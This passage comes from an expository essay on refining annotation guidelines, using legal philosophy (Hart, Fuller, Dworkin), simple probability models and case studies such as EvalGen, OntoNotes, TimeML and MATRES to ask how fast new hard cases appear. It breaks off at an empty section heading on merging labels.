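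Fuller then imagined local patriots who want to mount a fully working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Opponents who think it an eyesore cite the rule against vehicles. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but it's far from obvious that the rule should exclude it. Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller would have had little objection to the idea of a penumbra. He used the truck to challenge the idea that language alone determines the core.

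Fuller's second example is a law that makes it an offense to sleep in a railway station. Police arrest a passenger who has fallen asleep sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the man with the blanket and released the passenger would really have been unfaithful to the law.

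The website will receive comments like the truck. When a regular announces that she has won a prize, a friend replies, "Congratulations, you lucky idiot". The reply is an attack under the guideline's wording because it calls another participant an idiot. Annotators who think about why the website wants to find attacks will disagree. If Fuller is right, a team can't identify the core by checking which comments fit the words, and hard cases may turn up among comments that everyone assumed were settled.

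A guideline writer can respond by stating the purpose, which is to stop the website's readers from driving each other away. Annotators can then label the friendly reply "not" without a special rule about jokes. One such sentence might settle more comments than several narrow clarifications. But the fifth premise applies to a purpose as much as to a definition, because a purpose also introduces new general terms, and annotators may disagree about what drives people away.

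Fuller's account of easy cases also suggests a test. The team can write down several purposes the guideline might serve, such as protecting readers' feelings, keeping discussions on topic and satisfying advertisers, and then label each comment under each purpose. "You are a worthless liar" is an attack under all three. The label for the friendly reply may depend on the purpose, since an advertiser might object to the word "idiot" even if the prizewinner doesn't. Comments that get the same label under every purpose are safely in the core, and for the rest the team has to choose between purposes.

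### Dworkin's objection: hard cases with right answers

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that judges in hard cases are free to choose. One of his best-known examples is *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case from 1889 in which a grandson had murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. The statutes on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that people should not profit from their own wrongs. Dworkin argued that such principles are part of the law. He thought a judge should look for the answer that best fits and justifies the law as a whole, and that there is almost always one, even if able lawyers disagree about what it is.

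Hart had already considered the idea that judges draw out something latent in a rule. He took this as a proposal to use the word "rule" more broadly, and he didn't accept it. He preferred to say that laws are incomplete and that judges fill the gaps rationally, in light of social aims.

Dworkin's view would not by itself lower the hard-case rate, because careful readers may still disagree about a comment that has a right answer. It would change how the adjudicator should handle such a comment. On Hart's view the adjudicator is making policy, so the decision belongs with whoever is responsible for the website's policy, whereas on Dworkin's view the adjudicator should first study the earlier rulings and look for the principle behind them.

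Suppose the team has ruled that an insult to a lawyer who uses the site is an attack, but an insult to a politician who never visits is not. One principle that explains both rulings is that the site protects its users. Under that principle, the name "Bob_is_a_liar" is an attack if Bob uses the site. The team's earlier rulings therefore gave some guidance about names, even though the team had never considered them.

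A team could test how much guidance its past rulings contain by giving several adjudicators the same record of decisions and a set of new hard cases to label separately. If they chose the same labels much more often than people who had only the guideline, the team could add the record, or the principles behind it, to the guideline. Their agreement wouldn't prove Dworkin right, since adjudicators with similar values might agree for that reason alone. But whether or not he was right, the hard-case rate would fall if annotators using the longer guideline reached the same answers.

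### Whether people know what they want before they see the cases

The fourth premise is partly a claim about psychology. If guideline writers discover what they want only by judging cases, they can't refine the guideline until those cases arrive. But if they already know what they want and just haven't written it down, a long enough interview could draw out most of the guideline at the start.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched people set standards and apply them at the same time. Nine practitioners who had built products with language models used EvalGen, a tool for writing automatic checks on a model's output. The researchers supplied a task in which GPT-3.5-Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describe them. For up to 40 minutes, participants wrote or edited criteria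 for good output, graded examples as good or bad, and talked through their reasoning as they worked.

Shankar and colleagues found that participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but that grading led them to change those criteria, which the researchers called criteria drift. They observed two forms of it in the same five participants, who wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require only most entities to be proper nouns.

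All the participants had a criterion against entities with hashtags, but they interpreted it differently. One didn't want the model to extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while another accepted "Nike" as long as the model dropped the symbol. A third began to rethink what the criterion meant after noticing that the outputs handled hashtags inconsistently, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

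The hashtags fit Hart's description well. People had a general aim, met a case they hadn't considered and had to decide what they wanted. The change from "all" to "most" is different, because the original criterion clearly made those outputs bad, so the participants were changing their minds about cases in the core. Hart's premise explains why new rules keep appearing, but this second kind of drift also overturns old labels. Several participants went back and changed earlier grades. One of them resisted doing so, and twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

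The study doesn't show how unsettled people's aims really were. One participant who graded before choosing any criteria reported finding rules that the prompt had left out, which could mean inventing them or remembering them. Shankar and colleagues attribute some of the mismatch between grades and automatic checks to criteria that participants held but had not put into words. Most participants were also working on somebody else's task for the first time, so they had had little chance to form views about it. The criteria of a moderator with ten years' experience might drift much less.

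Earlier work had found something similar in ordinary data labeling. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014), Todd Kulesza and colleagues called changes in a person's idea of a category during labeling "concept evolution". They built a tool that let people sort items into groups and revise the groups as they went, so people did not need to know their final standard at the start. Over five experiments, including a controlled laboratory study, they found that the tool helped people label more consistently.

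Convergence depends on whether drift slows down. Shankar and colleagues doubted that their participants would have settled on fixed criteria after another hour or two, because the criteria had adapted to the particular outputs that participants saw. They compared this to courts, which keep refining their standards as new cases come in. They also acknowledged that participants didn't have time for many iterations, and only three of the nine went back for another round on their criteria.

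Their argument gives good reason to expect drift to restart when the material changes, for example when a developer switches to a model that makes different mistakes. It's weaker when the material stays the same. Someone who has graded 2,000 outputs from one model has seen most of its common mistakes, and the next 100 should contain fewer surprises than the first 100.

A direct test would not be difficult. One person could grade 1,000 outputs from an unchanged source in batches of 100, log every change to the criteria, and regrade a random sample of earlier outputs after each batch. A comparison group would work from fixed criteria to show how much grades vary through inconsistency alone. If the criteria changed less with each batch, Hart's fourth premise would still be true of cases nobody had imagined, but such cases would rarely affect a team whose material stayed the same. Published counts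 of such changes are hard to find.

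## How fast new hard cases should appear

Hart's argument guarantees that some possible comment will always be in doubt, but it doesn't establish how often such comments arrive. Estimating that rate requires assumptions about how comments vary and how many of them one ruling settles. The most favorable assumptions give a simple model, and dropping them one at a time shows which ones matter. Unless attributed to a named paper, the calculations below apply elementary probability to the invented website and are not findings from annotation research.

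### One line and one cutoff

Suppose that every comment has a degree of hostility between 0 and 1, that comments are spread evenly over this range, and that every comment above a fixed cutoff should be labeled "attack". Nobody knows the cutoff in advance, but the team reaches the right answer on every comment it discusses. Each ruling also applies to other comments. For example, if a comment at 0.7 is an attack, so is every more hostile comment.

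The rulings then leave one undecided stretch, between the most hostile comment ruled "not" and the mildest comment ruled "attack". A new comment is a hard case if it falls within that stretch. Because comments are spread evenly, the length of the stretch equals the share of new comments that are hard cases.

Courts sometimes search for a cutoff in this way. *A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2010) cites four US Supreme Court decisions on how far punitive damages may exceed compensatory damages. The Court accepted a ratio of 4 to 1 in 1991, indicated in 1993 that 10 to 1 would be tolerable, and rejected 500 to 1 in 1996 and 145 to 1 in 2003. These four decisions alone left ratios between 10 to 1 and 145 to 1 unsettled.

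To find the average length of the stretch after n random comments, start with the part above the cutoff. That part is longer than t only if all n comments missed the interval of length t just above the cutoff, which happens with probability (1 − t)^n. Adding up these probabilities over every possible t gives an average of about 1/(n + 1). The part below the cutoff has the same average, so

expected hard-case rate ≈ 2/(n + 1)

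For a cutoff at c, the exact figure is (2 − c^(n+1) − (1 − c)^(n+1)) / (n + 1), which differs noticeably only for the first few comments.

The rate at which new hard cases appear tends to zero, but their total number grows without limit. The total is the sum of the rates at each step, 2(1/1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows roughly like twice the natural logarithm of n. In the table, the cutoff is in the middle of the line.

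| Comments read | Chance that the next is a hard case | Hard cases so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 2% | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 13.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 18.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 27.4 |

The team meets about 14 hard cases in the first 1,000 comments and about 14 more in the next 999,000. New hard cases never stop appearing under this guideline, but the share of comments that raise them shrinks toward zero.

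A real guideline has to answer many unconnected questions, such as when a joke between friends goes too far and how harshly a reader may criticize someone's profession. If there are 100 such questions, each with its own line and cutoff, and each receives one comment in 100, the rate of new hard cases after n comments is about 200/n, or 20 percent after 1,000 comments and 2 percent after 10,000. Reaching a given rate takes a hundred times as many comments as it would with one question, but the rate still tends to zero.

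### When the team goes looking for hard cases

In this model, once the team has read 1,000 randomly sampled comments, it will learn nothing from about 998 of the next 1,000. Many teams therefore use a mined sample, made up of comments on which annotators or models disagree.

If the website's team always discusses the comment in the middle of the undecided stretch, each ruling halves that stretch. The stretch covers less than 0.1 percent of comments after ten rulings and about one in a million after 20. Getting below 0.1 percent with randomly chosen comments would take about 2,000 of them.

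But all 20 of those comments were hard cases. A team that tracked only the share of hard cases in its batches would have recorded 100 percent in every round and might have concluded that the guideline was not improving. So a steady yield from mining is not evidence of a steady hard-case rate.

The effort needed to find the comments is more informative. After 10 rulings, someone searching at random would need to read about 1,000 comments to find one in the undecided stretch, and after 11 rulings about 2,000. A team can estimate the rate by logging how many comments it screens for each hard case, provided that it screens them in random order and recognizes the hard ones. Screening by model disagreement doesn't meet this condition, because models can all give the same confident answer to a comment that divides careful readers. It is safest to use two samples in each round, a mined one to improve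 the guideline and a random one to measure it.

Court dockets are also mined samples. Baker and Mezzetti note that their results would be the same if people settled the clear cases out of court and judges saw only cases on which the law was uncertain. They also describe a 1977 model by Paul Rubin in which people litigate over inefficient rules more often than efficient ones, because overturning an inefficient rule is worth more to them. The law in Rubin's model drifts toward efficiency even if judges decide at random. In both models, the cases that reach a court are a poor guide to how much of the law is in doubt, which supports Hart's warning to lawyers who study only disputed cases.

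### When each ruling has a cost

In the simple model, the team discusses every hard case. Baker and Mezzetti drop this assumption. Their court faces the same line and the same unknown cutoff. It can fully investigate a case at cost C and learn the right answer, or decide it at no cost by analogy with an earlier case and risk an error with loss L. An investigation also helps later judges by shortening the undecided stretch. The court multiplies the value of each later period by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, so a δ close to 1 describes a patient court.

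Such a court never investigates every undecided case, however little effort investigation takes. Suppose a narrow band at one end of the stretch takes up a share ε of the whole. Deciding a case in the band by analogy causes an error only if the cutoff is also in the band. As the band narrows, the effort saved by not investigating shrinks in proportion to ε, while the expected loss from errors shrinks in proportion to ε², so in a narrow enough band the saving always exceeds the loss.

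The long-run outcome depends on whether C exceeds half of L. A judge who guesses will be right at least half the time on the best available evidence, so L/2 is the most that an investigation can save on the case itself. If C is no more than L/2, Baker and Mezzetti prove that the court goes on learning until it knows the cutoff exactly. If C is greater, the law settles while the cutoff is still unknown. The court stops investigating once the undecided stretch is no longer than

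4(1 − δ)(2C − L) / (δL)

and from then on treats the middle of the stretch as the cutoff.

In annotation, a discussion among three people costs much more than one wrong label, so C will normally exceed L/2. Suppose it costs 100 times as much. If δ is the chance that another comment will need a label, a project with a δ of 0.99999 can expect to label about 100,000 comments. By Baker and Mezzetti's formula, its team should stop holding discussions once about 0.8 percent of comments are undecided. A project that expects only 1,000 comments should stop at about 80 percent. So one guideline might stop changing with almost no undecided comments and another with a great many, because the first team had more labeling ahead of it.

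In the model, a rational court will also sometimes reverse itself. Suppose the undecided stretch runs from 0.2 to 0.8 and the court investigates only cases between 0.4 and 0.6. It decides a case at 0.62 by analogy with the one at 0.8. Then it investigates a case at 0.58 and finds that it belongs with the one at 0.2. The undecided stretch now runs from 0.58 to 0.8, and the court investigates only cases between 0.64 and 0.74. It therefore decides the next case at 0.62 the opposite way, by analogy with the one at 0.58. Baker and Mezzetti illustrate this with cases about boys of ten and eleven who climb a fence and hurt themselves in a sand pit.

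They prove that reversals of this kind can happen for as long as the court is still learning. In the published version, Baker and Mezzetti (2012) add that inconsistencies become less likely as it learns. So for a website, some overturned labels are a normal result of improving the guideline, and the share of labels each revision overturns should fall over time. If it doesn't, one of the model's assumptions is probably wrong, most likely the assumption that comments keep coming from the same source or the assumption that a single scale captures all their differences.

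### More features and hidden exceptions

Besides hostility, comments differ in how clearly they identify a target, how public the target is and how well the commenter and target know each other. Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm chooses which examples people should label. Researchers in this field use the term "disagreement region" for the set of items on which two rules can give different answers even though both fit every label so far. If the items lie on one line and the rule is a single cutoff, this region is the stretch that is still undecided. Otherwise its size depends on which rules the team is willing to consider.

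Suppose there are two features and the boundary between the labels can bend in any direction, so a ruling settles only similar comments. If n rulings are scattered over a unit square, neighboring rulings are roughly 1/√n apart. The boundary then runs through an undecided band about that wide, so the hard-case rate falls like 1/√n. With d features, the distance shrinks like n^(−1/d), so halving the rate takes 2^d times as many comments, which is four times as many with two features and about 1,000 times as many with ten. The rate still tends to zero, but too slowly for a team that labels 200 comments a round to notice.

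The decline is much faster if the boundary has a simple shape. When comments are spread evenly and the boundary is a straight line, one ruling eliminates many possible lines, and the rate again falls roughly like 1/n. Unlike a list of separate rulings, a principle that connects the features, such as "the site protects its users", has a similar effect, because a ruling about usernames then also affects how to judge insults to a profession.

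Assuming a single cutoff also rules out exceptions. If an exception, however narrow, could be anywhere on the line, ruling that comments at 0.80 and 0.82 are attacks would not settle whether a comment at 0.81 is one. Each ruling would settle only the comment it was about, so the disagreement region would always cover nearly everything.

People do better than this because they assume that exceptions have a certain breadth. If the narrowest possible exception covers 1 percent of the line, two attacks less than 1 percent apart settle everything between them, and about 700 random comments usually leave almost no gaps wider than that. Open texture is a reason to doubt any such minimum, since an unforeseen exception might be narrower. But careful readers don't hesitate over every comment for which somebody could invent an exception. They apply Hart's rule even though it ends in "unless …". The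 disagreement region can therefore be much larger than the penumbra.

Some models of courts also don't use a simple cutoff. Callander and Clark, in *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World*, assume a complicated relationship between the facts of a case and its proper outcome. In their account, courts can't be sure how to resolve some combinations of facts until they see them in a real case. This is close to Hart's example of the electric toy car, and it implies that a ruling may be little help in deciding cases that look similar.

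The closest predecessor to Baker and Mezzetti's work is a 2007 model by Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer. In it, judges can't overrule a precedent but can distinguish it by pointing to a further feature of the new case. Adding "unless the writer is quoting someone else" to a website's rule about insults is a distinction of this kind. According to Baker and Mezzetti's summary, the model's main result, the Cardozo Theorem, is that such distinctions improve the law on average, even when judges are biased. The theorem doesn't imply that judges run out of distinctions to draw.

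### When the material changes

Everything so far assumes that comments keep coming from the same source. Suppose instead that the conversation changes so completely after every 1,000 comments that earlier rulings no longer help. The team then starts again with a full line each time and meets about 14 more hard cases in the next 1,000 comments. The rate of new hard cases stays at about 1.4 percent, no matter how many years the team works. If the conversation changes this completely every 100 comments, the rate is about 9 percent.

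A website that rewrites its policy on harmful content can cause the same thing even if the comments don't change. Real changes are rarely so complete. A team could measure the hard-case rate just before and just after a change to test how much its old rulings still help.

Revisions can also slow the decline by creating new hard cases. The invented clarification that limited attacks to faults of "character or intelligence" made "you're ugly" a hard case, though it had been clear before. The hard-case rate stops falling when a typical revision puts as many comments in doubt as it settles. This is most likely late in a project, when each new rule settles few comments but its wording can still affect many.

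### Kinds of difficulty as species

A team could sort comments into kinds, such as quoted insults and insulting usernames, instead of placing them on a line. The first comment of each kind is a hard case. The team then writes a rule, and later comments of that kind are easy. The hard-case rate is therefore the chance that the next comment belongs to a kind the team hasn't seen.

Statisticians can estimate the chance that the next item will be of a new kind without knowing how many kinds exist. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of items. If 12 kinds appeared once among 1,000 random comments, the estimate is 1.2 percent. This works because any of the 1,000 comments could equally well have arrived last. The last comment would have been the first of its kind only if no other comment belonged to that kind, which is true of 12 of the comments.

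With numbers this small, the margin of error is close to a percentage point on either side. The team must also record the kind of every comment in the sample, including those that an existing rule settled. If it logs only the comments that no rule settled, each kind appears in the log exactly once, because the team writes a rule after seeing the first example.

As long as the mixture of kinds stays the same, the chance that the next comment is of a new kind tends to zero, even if there are infinitely many kinds. The shares of all the kinds add up to 100 percent, so some finite number of kinds makes up 99 percent of comments, and each of those will turn up eventually. The same is true of 99.9 percent. The exception is a comment so unusual that a ruling on it never helps with any other. If 3 percent of comments are like that, the rate of new kinds can't fall below 3 percent.

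If the material is stable and new rules don't disrupt old ones, the disagreement about whether refinement converges narrows to whether a fixed share of comments are one of a kind. Hard cases would keep appearing at a steady rate only if they are. That depends partly on the guideline writer, because a broad enough rule can group unusual comments into a single kind.

The decline can still be slow. Under Heaps' law, which linguists use to describe how a text's vocabulary grows with its length, the number of kinds is proportional to n^β, with β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, finding twice as many kinds takes four times as many items. In large samples that follow the law, β is roughly the share of kinds that have appeared only once. If the 12 kinds seen once were half of 24 kinds in all, β would be about 0.5, and the website could expect the following.

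| Comments read | Kinds found | Chance that the next is a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 1.2% |
| 4,000 | 48 | 0.6% |
| 16,000 | 96 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 240 | 0.12% |

Hard cases become ten times rarer, but the guideline needs ten times as many rules, and annotators have to remember all of them. The slips caused by a guideline of 240 rules might well outnumber the hard cases it prevents. An exponent of 0.5 also describes the wandering boundary with two features, where the total number of hard cases grows like √n. At an exponent of 0.9, as with ten features, halving the rate of new hard cases takes about 1,000 times as many comments.

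### Saturation in interview research

Researchers who code interviews have long needed to know when new codes stop appearing, a point they call saturation. In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) tracked how a codebook approached saturation. They analyzed 60 interviews about sexual behavior and how honestly people report it, first with 30 women in Ghana and then with 30 in Nigeria. After every six interviews, they counted the new codes and the changes to existing definitions.

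| Interviews | New codes | Definition changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 (Ghana) | 80 | 4 |
| 7–12 | 20 | 17 |
| 13–18 | 5 | 7 |
| 19–24 | 2 | 3 |
| 25–30 | 2 | 2 |
| 31–36 (Nigeria) | 2 | 3 |
| 37–42 | 0 | 0 |
| 43–48 | 1 | 0 |
| 49–54 | 1 | 0 |
| 55–60 | 1 | 0 |

Guest and colleagues concluded that saturation had mostly occurred by the twelfth interview. In their counts, new codes became rare faster than either model predicts. Going from 6 interviews to 12 added 20 codes, going from 12 to 24 added 7, and going from 24 to 48 added 5, even though the interviews in the second country begin in that last interval. Under the cutoff model, each doubling adds about the same number of hard cases, and under Heaps' law each adds more than the one before.

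The late codes were mostly rare, as the species model predicts. Of the 36 codes that applied to the most interviews, 34 (94 percent) had appeared within the first six interviews, compared with 62 percent of the least common codes.

This record gives the most reason to expect refinement to converge, but its task was narrower than the website's. All the women answered the same questions in the same order. The codes are also topics that came up in interviews, so a new code is more like a new label than a doubtful comment. Of the ten codes whose core definition changed, seven became more inclusive, so they could cover material that might otherwise have needed a new code. Definition changes are more comparable to guideline revisions than new codes are, since 28 of the 36 affected only the instructions on when to use a code. No definitions changed in the last 24 interviews.

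Saturation takes longer to reach with more varied material. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies*, a review of qualitative health research, notes that Guest and colleagues had a relatively uniform sample and a focused aim. It cites Hagaman and Wutich, who needed 20 to 40 interviews to reach saturation on broad themes that cut across several research sites.

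The result also depends on how finely the researchers divide their codes. Solen, Davidson and colleagues (2026), in *It just kind of shows that I went somewhere*, interviewed 18 people who share their exercise data online. They declared saturation because the last five interviews had added only one of the final 58 mid-level codes. They chose not to count the 130 low-level codes, since several new ones could appear without adding anything to the higher levels. A guideline team faces the same choice when it decides whether an insulting profile picture is a new kind of difficulty or another insulting username.

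A complete set of codes also doesn't mean that people apply them consistently. Díaz, Pérez and colleagues (2021) argue in *Applying Inter-rater Reliability and Agreement in Grounded Theory Studies in Software Engineering* that saturation is enough for a researcher working alone, but that a group must continue until it reaches both saturation and agreement. The website's two labels were saturated on the first day, and the doubt was always about which to choose.

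### How much a quiet stretch proves

Many researchers now fix a stopping rule in advance. One rule, which the review of health research attributes to Francis and colleagues, is to analyze an initial sample of perhaps ten interviews and then stop after perhaps three more that yield nothing new. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, proposed counting the distinct codes in a first set of interviews and dividing the number of new codes in the next few interviews by that count. Researchers commonly stop when the result is 5 percent or less. *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives on the Impact of Allied Health Student*, a study of aged-care homes in Australia, used this method on interviews with residents' families. The number of new codes fell from 22 in the first interview to none by the fifth.

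The percentage can mislead because it compares the number of new codes with the number already found. Suppose the first four interviews produce 40 codes and the next two produce one new code each. New information is 2/40, exactly 5 percent, so the researcher may stop even though every interview so far has contained something new.

Kondo, Alfadel and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical study on declined proposals*, used a stricter rule. They read discussions of rejected proposals to change the programming language Go and sorted the reasons for rejection. They stopped looking for new reasons once 50 randomly chosen proposals in a row had produced none, which happened after 90 proposals. They then refined the coding guide over four batches of 20 until two coders reached a kappa of 0.876, and applied it to all 448 rejected proposals.

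By the usual 95 percent standard, 50 items in a row without a new code only rule out rates above about 6 percent per item. If the true rate were 6 percent, a run that long would still happen about one time in 20, since 0.94^50 is about 0.045. Three interviews in a row without a new code only rule out rates above 63 percent.

A team that waits for a run of items without a new code also gets many chances to see such a run. If each item had a constant 3 percent chance of containing a new code, the team would reach 50 items in a row without one after about 120 items on average. Stopping after 90 items would be expected if the set of reasons were complete, but it would also be unsurprising if new reasons kept appearing at a steady 3 percent.

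Such a rule could miss the least common of the nine reasons for rejection in Kondo and colleagues' final count. That reason, a license problem, accounted for two of the 448 proposals, and a random sample of 100 would miss both about 60 percent of the time. For most purposes this would hardly matter, because a kind of case this rare adds little to the hard-case rate.

Ruling out a rate of new hard cases above 1 percent takes about 300 items in a row without one, and ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. The team should set the number of items in advance and draw them at random, since otherwise it can wait for a lucky run.

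## How a revision raises agreement: clarifying, merging and narrowing

If the website's team reads 300 random comments in a row without finding a new hard case, its rules may now cover nearly everything readers post, or it may have stopped asking annotators the questions that divided them. If it deletes the label "sarcasm", for example, it will record no more disagreements about sarcasm. Extending the rules and removing questions both raise agreement, but only extending the rules gives the website answers it didn't have before.

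### Seven kinds of revision

Some of the examples in this table assume that the website has more labels than its original two.

| Revision | Example | Effect on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpen a definition | "Demeans" now covers bad qualities that a comment only implies | Settles some, though the new wording may create others |
| Add an example or exception | Quoting an insult to complain about it is not an attack | Settles comments that closely resemble the example |
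| Add a tie-breaking rule | A comment that criticizes an argument and insults its author is an attack | Settles them by convention |
| Merge labels | "Mild attack" and "severe attack" become "attack" | Removes the question of severity |
| Drop a label | The team deletes "sarcasm" | Removes the question, but annotators must know which label sarcastic comments now get |
| Add an "unclear" label | Annotators may choose "unclear" when they can defend both answers | Leaves the old question open and adds a new one about what is unclear |
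| Exclude a kind of item | Annotators skip sarcastic comments | Removes the question for those comments and adds one about which comments to skip |

Excluding items can make a guideline look better while leaving more comments without a settled label. Suppose that 24 of 200 comments are hard cases, and that 20 of the 200 are sarcastic, including 12 of the hard cases. If the team excludes sarcasm, the hard-case rate falls from 12 percent to about 7 percent (12 of 180). But the website now has no label for the 20 sarcastic comments, eight of which the old guideline settled. Counting the 12 remaining hard cases, 32 of the 200 comments, or 16 percent, now lack a settled label. A team that narrows its task should therefore also report how much of the material it no longer labels.

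### OntoNotes: redrawing the senses of verbs

WordNet, a large electronic dictionary of English, lists 22 senses of the verb "drive", and annotators often can't agree on which one a sentence uses. *OntoNotes* (Hovy, Marcus and colleagues, 2006) describes a project that aimed for 90 percent agreement on word senses. Linguists first grouped the WordNet senses into broader ones. Driving a truck, driving to school and driving a taxi went into one group, while driving a nail and driving somebody mad went into another, for forcing something into a position or state. Two annotators then labeled 50 sentences containing the verb. If they agreed on fewer than 90 percent, the linguists revised the groups.

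In *Criteria for the Manual Grouping of Verb Senses*, Duffield, Hwang and colleagues (2007) report that when a verb failed the first test, a second linguist looked at where the annotators had disagreed and regrouped the senses. Different annotators, who had not taken part in earlier discussions, then tested the new version. At this stage, a verb passed with 85 percent agreement. If it still fell short, a third linguist or sometimes the whole team regrouped its senses for a third and final test.

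By 2007 the team had grouped the senses of the 740 most frequent verbs in its *Wall Street Journal* texts and had at least partly regrouped those of 307 verbs. The verbs averaged 7 senses in WordNet and 3.75 in the new groups. Much of that reduction came before any test, since the linguists merged senses in their first drafts and the other 433 verbs never needed regrouping. The reduction therefore doesn't measure how much merging the disagreements caused.

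Agreement on the verb "split" rose from 42 to 95 percent of sentences after its grouping was revised. The first grouping depended on whether splitting something left incomplete pieces of a whole or smaller units that were complete in themselves. The second relied on a grammatical pattern, the alternation between "she split the log" and "the log split". The revision raised agreement by changing the question, so that annotators could look at the grammar of the sentence and no longer had to decide whether the resulting pieces were complete units.

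The verb "roll" had one sense for a way of moving, as in "The baby rolled over", and another for moving along a path, as in "She rolled over to the wall". The linguists supplied grammatical information and written commentary to distinguish them. These two senses still caused the most disagreements in two rounds of testing, so the team merged them.

Agreement doesn't depend only on the number of labels. The verb "kill" kept nine groups, far more than the average verb, and still reached 94 percent agreement on its first test. Duffield and colleagues report that simple, intuitive groups often worked well, while annotators without training in linguistics found some technical features confusing.

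Some of the verbs that passed on a second attempt probably did so by luck. If annotators would agree on 80 percent of sentences in the long run, a sample of 50 would reach 90 percent agreement about one time in 20 and 85 percent about one time in five, even without any revision. Chance could explain a move from 82 to 86 percent, but it can't explain the improvement in "split".

Duffield and colleagues also found that annotators sometimes couldn't get above 85 percent agreement on frequent verbs with many commonly used senses. An adjudicator had to resolve the disagreements carefully. The team could have raised agreement above the threshold for any of these verbs by merging senses until only one was left, so it presumably considered the remaining distinctions worth keeping.

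### TimeML: a model that grew

Annotation teams sometimes expand a scheme rather than narrow it. Early schemes for marking time in text covered absolute expressions such as "May 1, 1901" and ignored relative ones such as "last year". Later projects attached dates to selected events. Pustejovsky and colleagues write that this was still too restrictive for working out the order of events in a news story. TimeML, the standard they helped develop, added tags for events in general and for temporal links, which record whether one event happened before, during or after another.

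The model kept growing when it became an international standard. The developers added a link that distinguishes "I slept for two hours", which normally means one unbroken stretch, from "I flew for 300 hours", which means a total over many flights. They also removed parts that people found too hard to use. At one point, the sentence "John may not want to teach on Monday" needed three links to show that the teaching was only a possibility, and annotators couldn't add them accurately.

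TimeBank, the collection of news articles that came out of this work, contains 183 articles and 6,418 temporal links. *TimeBank 1.2 Documentation* (Pustejovsky, Littman and colleagues, 2006) reports that the first five annotators were also helping to develop TimeML, and that later annotators had to update the annotations to match the finished version.

Agreement on these links was only about 55 percent. *TIMELINE* (2023) attributes this to a scheme that did not specify when annotators should link two events. *NarrativeTime* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2024) lists the same figure as agreement on the type of link. It is unclear from these papers whether annotators disagreed more about which events to link or about how to label the links.

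Offering fewer labels did not solve the problem. The organizers of a competition called TempEval reused the TimeBank articles with a simpler set of relations, according to the TimeML project's website. Rogers and colleagues give 13 link types for TimeML and six for TempEval, but list a kappa of only 0.47 for TempEval. The TimeBank figure is an average of precision and recall, so the two can't be compared to see whether agreement rose or fell.

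### MATRES: fewer pairs and a simpler question

A later project, TimeBank-Dense, removed the choice of which events to link. Its annotators had to label every pair of events within two neighboring sentences, and kappa was between 0.56 and 0.64.

Many of those pairs had no clear answer. One article says that Serbian police tried to restore order and that at least 51 people were killed in clashes. One annotator could argue that the attempt came before the killings. Another could reply that order still had not been restored after the killings, so restoring it came later. Ning, Wu and Roth (2018), in *A Multi-Axis Annotation Scheme for Event Temporal Relations*, responded with a narrower scheme and used it to build the MATRES dataset.

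They first placed intentions, opinions and hypothetical events on timelines separate from the main story, and annotators compared only events on the same timeline. "Restore order" was an intention, so annotators no longer had to compare it with the killings.

They also dropped every question about when events ended. In a trial with paid online workers, 11 percent passed a qualifying test on which of two events ended first, and 50 percent passed one on which started first. Among workers who passed, accuracy was 37 percent on endings and 67 percent on beginnings. News reports often leave out how long events lasted, which may explain the difference.

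Finally, Ning and colleagues changed how annotators chose a label. They asked annotators whether the first event could have started before the second, and then whether the second could have started before the first. Two yeses meant "vague" and two noes meant "equal". This prompted them to consider both possibilities before choosing.

Two experts tested the scheme on about 100 events and 400 relations and reached a kappa of 0.84, compared with the 0.60s for earlier schemes. But they labeled relations only between events that both had already placed on the main timeline, so events they disagreed about in that first step, where kappa was 0.85, could not cause disagreements about relations. "Vague" had the lowest kappa of any label, 0.75, so having a label for doubtful cases did not stop the annotators from disagreeing about which cases were doubtful.

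MATRES kept only about 1,800 of the roughly 3,400 relations between verbs in TimeBank-Dense. Ning and colleagues say that comparisons across timelines need further study and that the duration of events is an important task in itself, and they don't claim that the omitted relations are unimportant.

But narrowing also settled some hard cases. Of the relations that appear in both datasets, TimeBank-Dense labeled 800 "vague", and MATRES gave 608 of these a definite label. Another 120 changed from a definite label to "vague", so the number with definite labels rose from 983 to 1,471. In one example, someone said a prayer when it became clear that controllers could not contact a plane. TimeBank-Dense labels the order of these two events "vague", perhaps because becoming clear can take time. MATRES compares only when the events start, and it has the realization starting before the prayer.

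A team can sometimes increase coverage without giving up agreement. Rogers and colleagues had two experts relabel the TimeBank-Dense texts by placing events on a timeline, which determines the relation between every pair. This produced 102,313 links, about eight times the 12,715 in TimeBank-Dense, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68. That agreement is lower than the expert figure for MATRES but comparable to the figures for earlier dense schemes.

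Their project also had a clear rule that annotators couldn't follow consistently. Suppose a story describes a man's return to Boston and his trip to the cinema, and mentions that he had already read the book. Readers tend to infer that he read it before setting off, because reading a book takes longer than getting to a cinema. Rogers and colleagues told annotators to attach such events to the timeline where the text mentioned them. The annotators still drew the inference at least some of the time, and this became a big source of disagreement.

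### What a merge does to the figures

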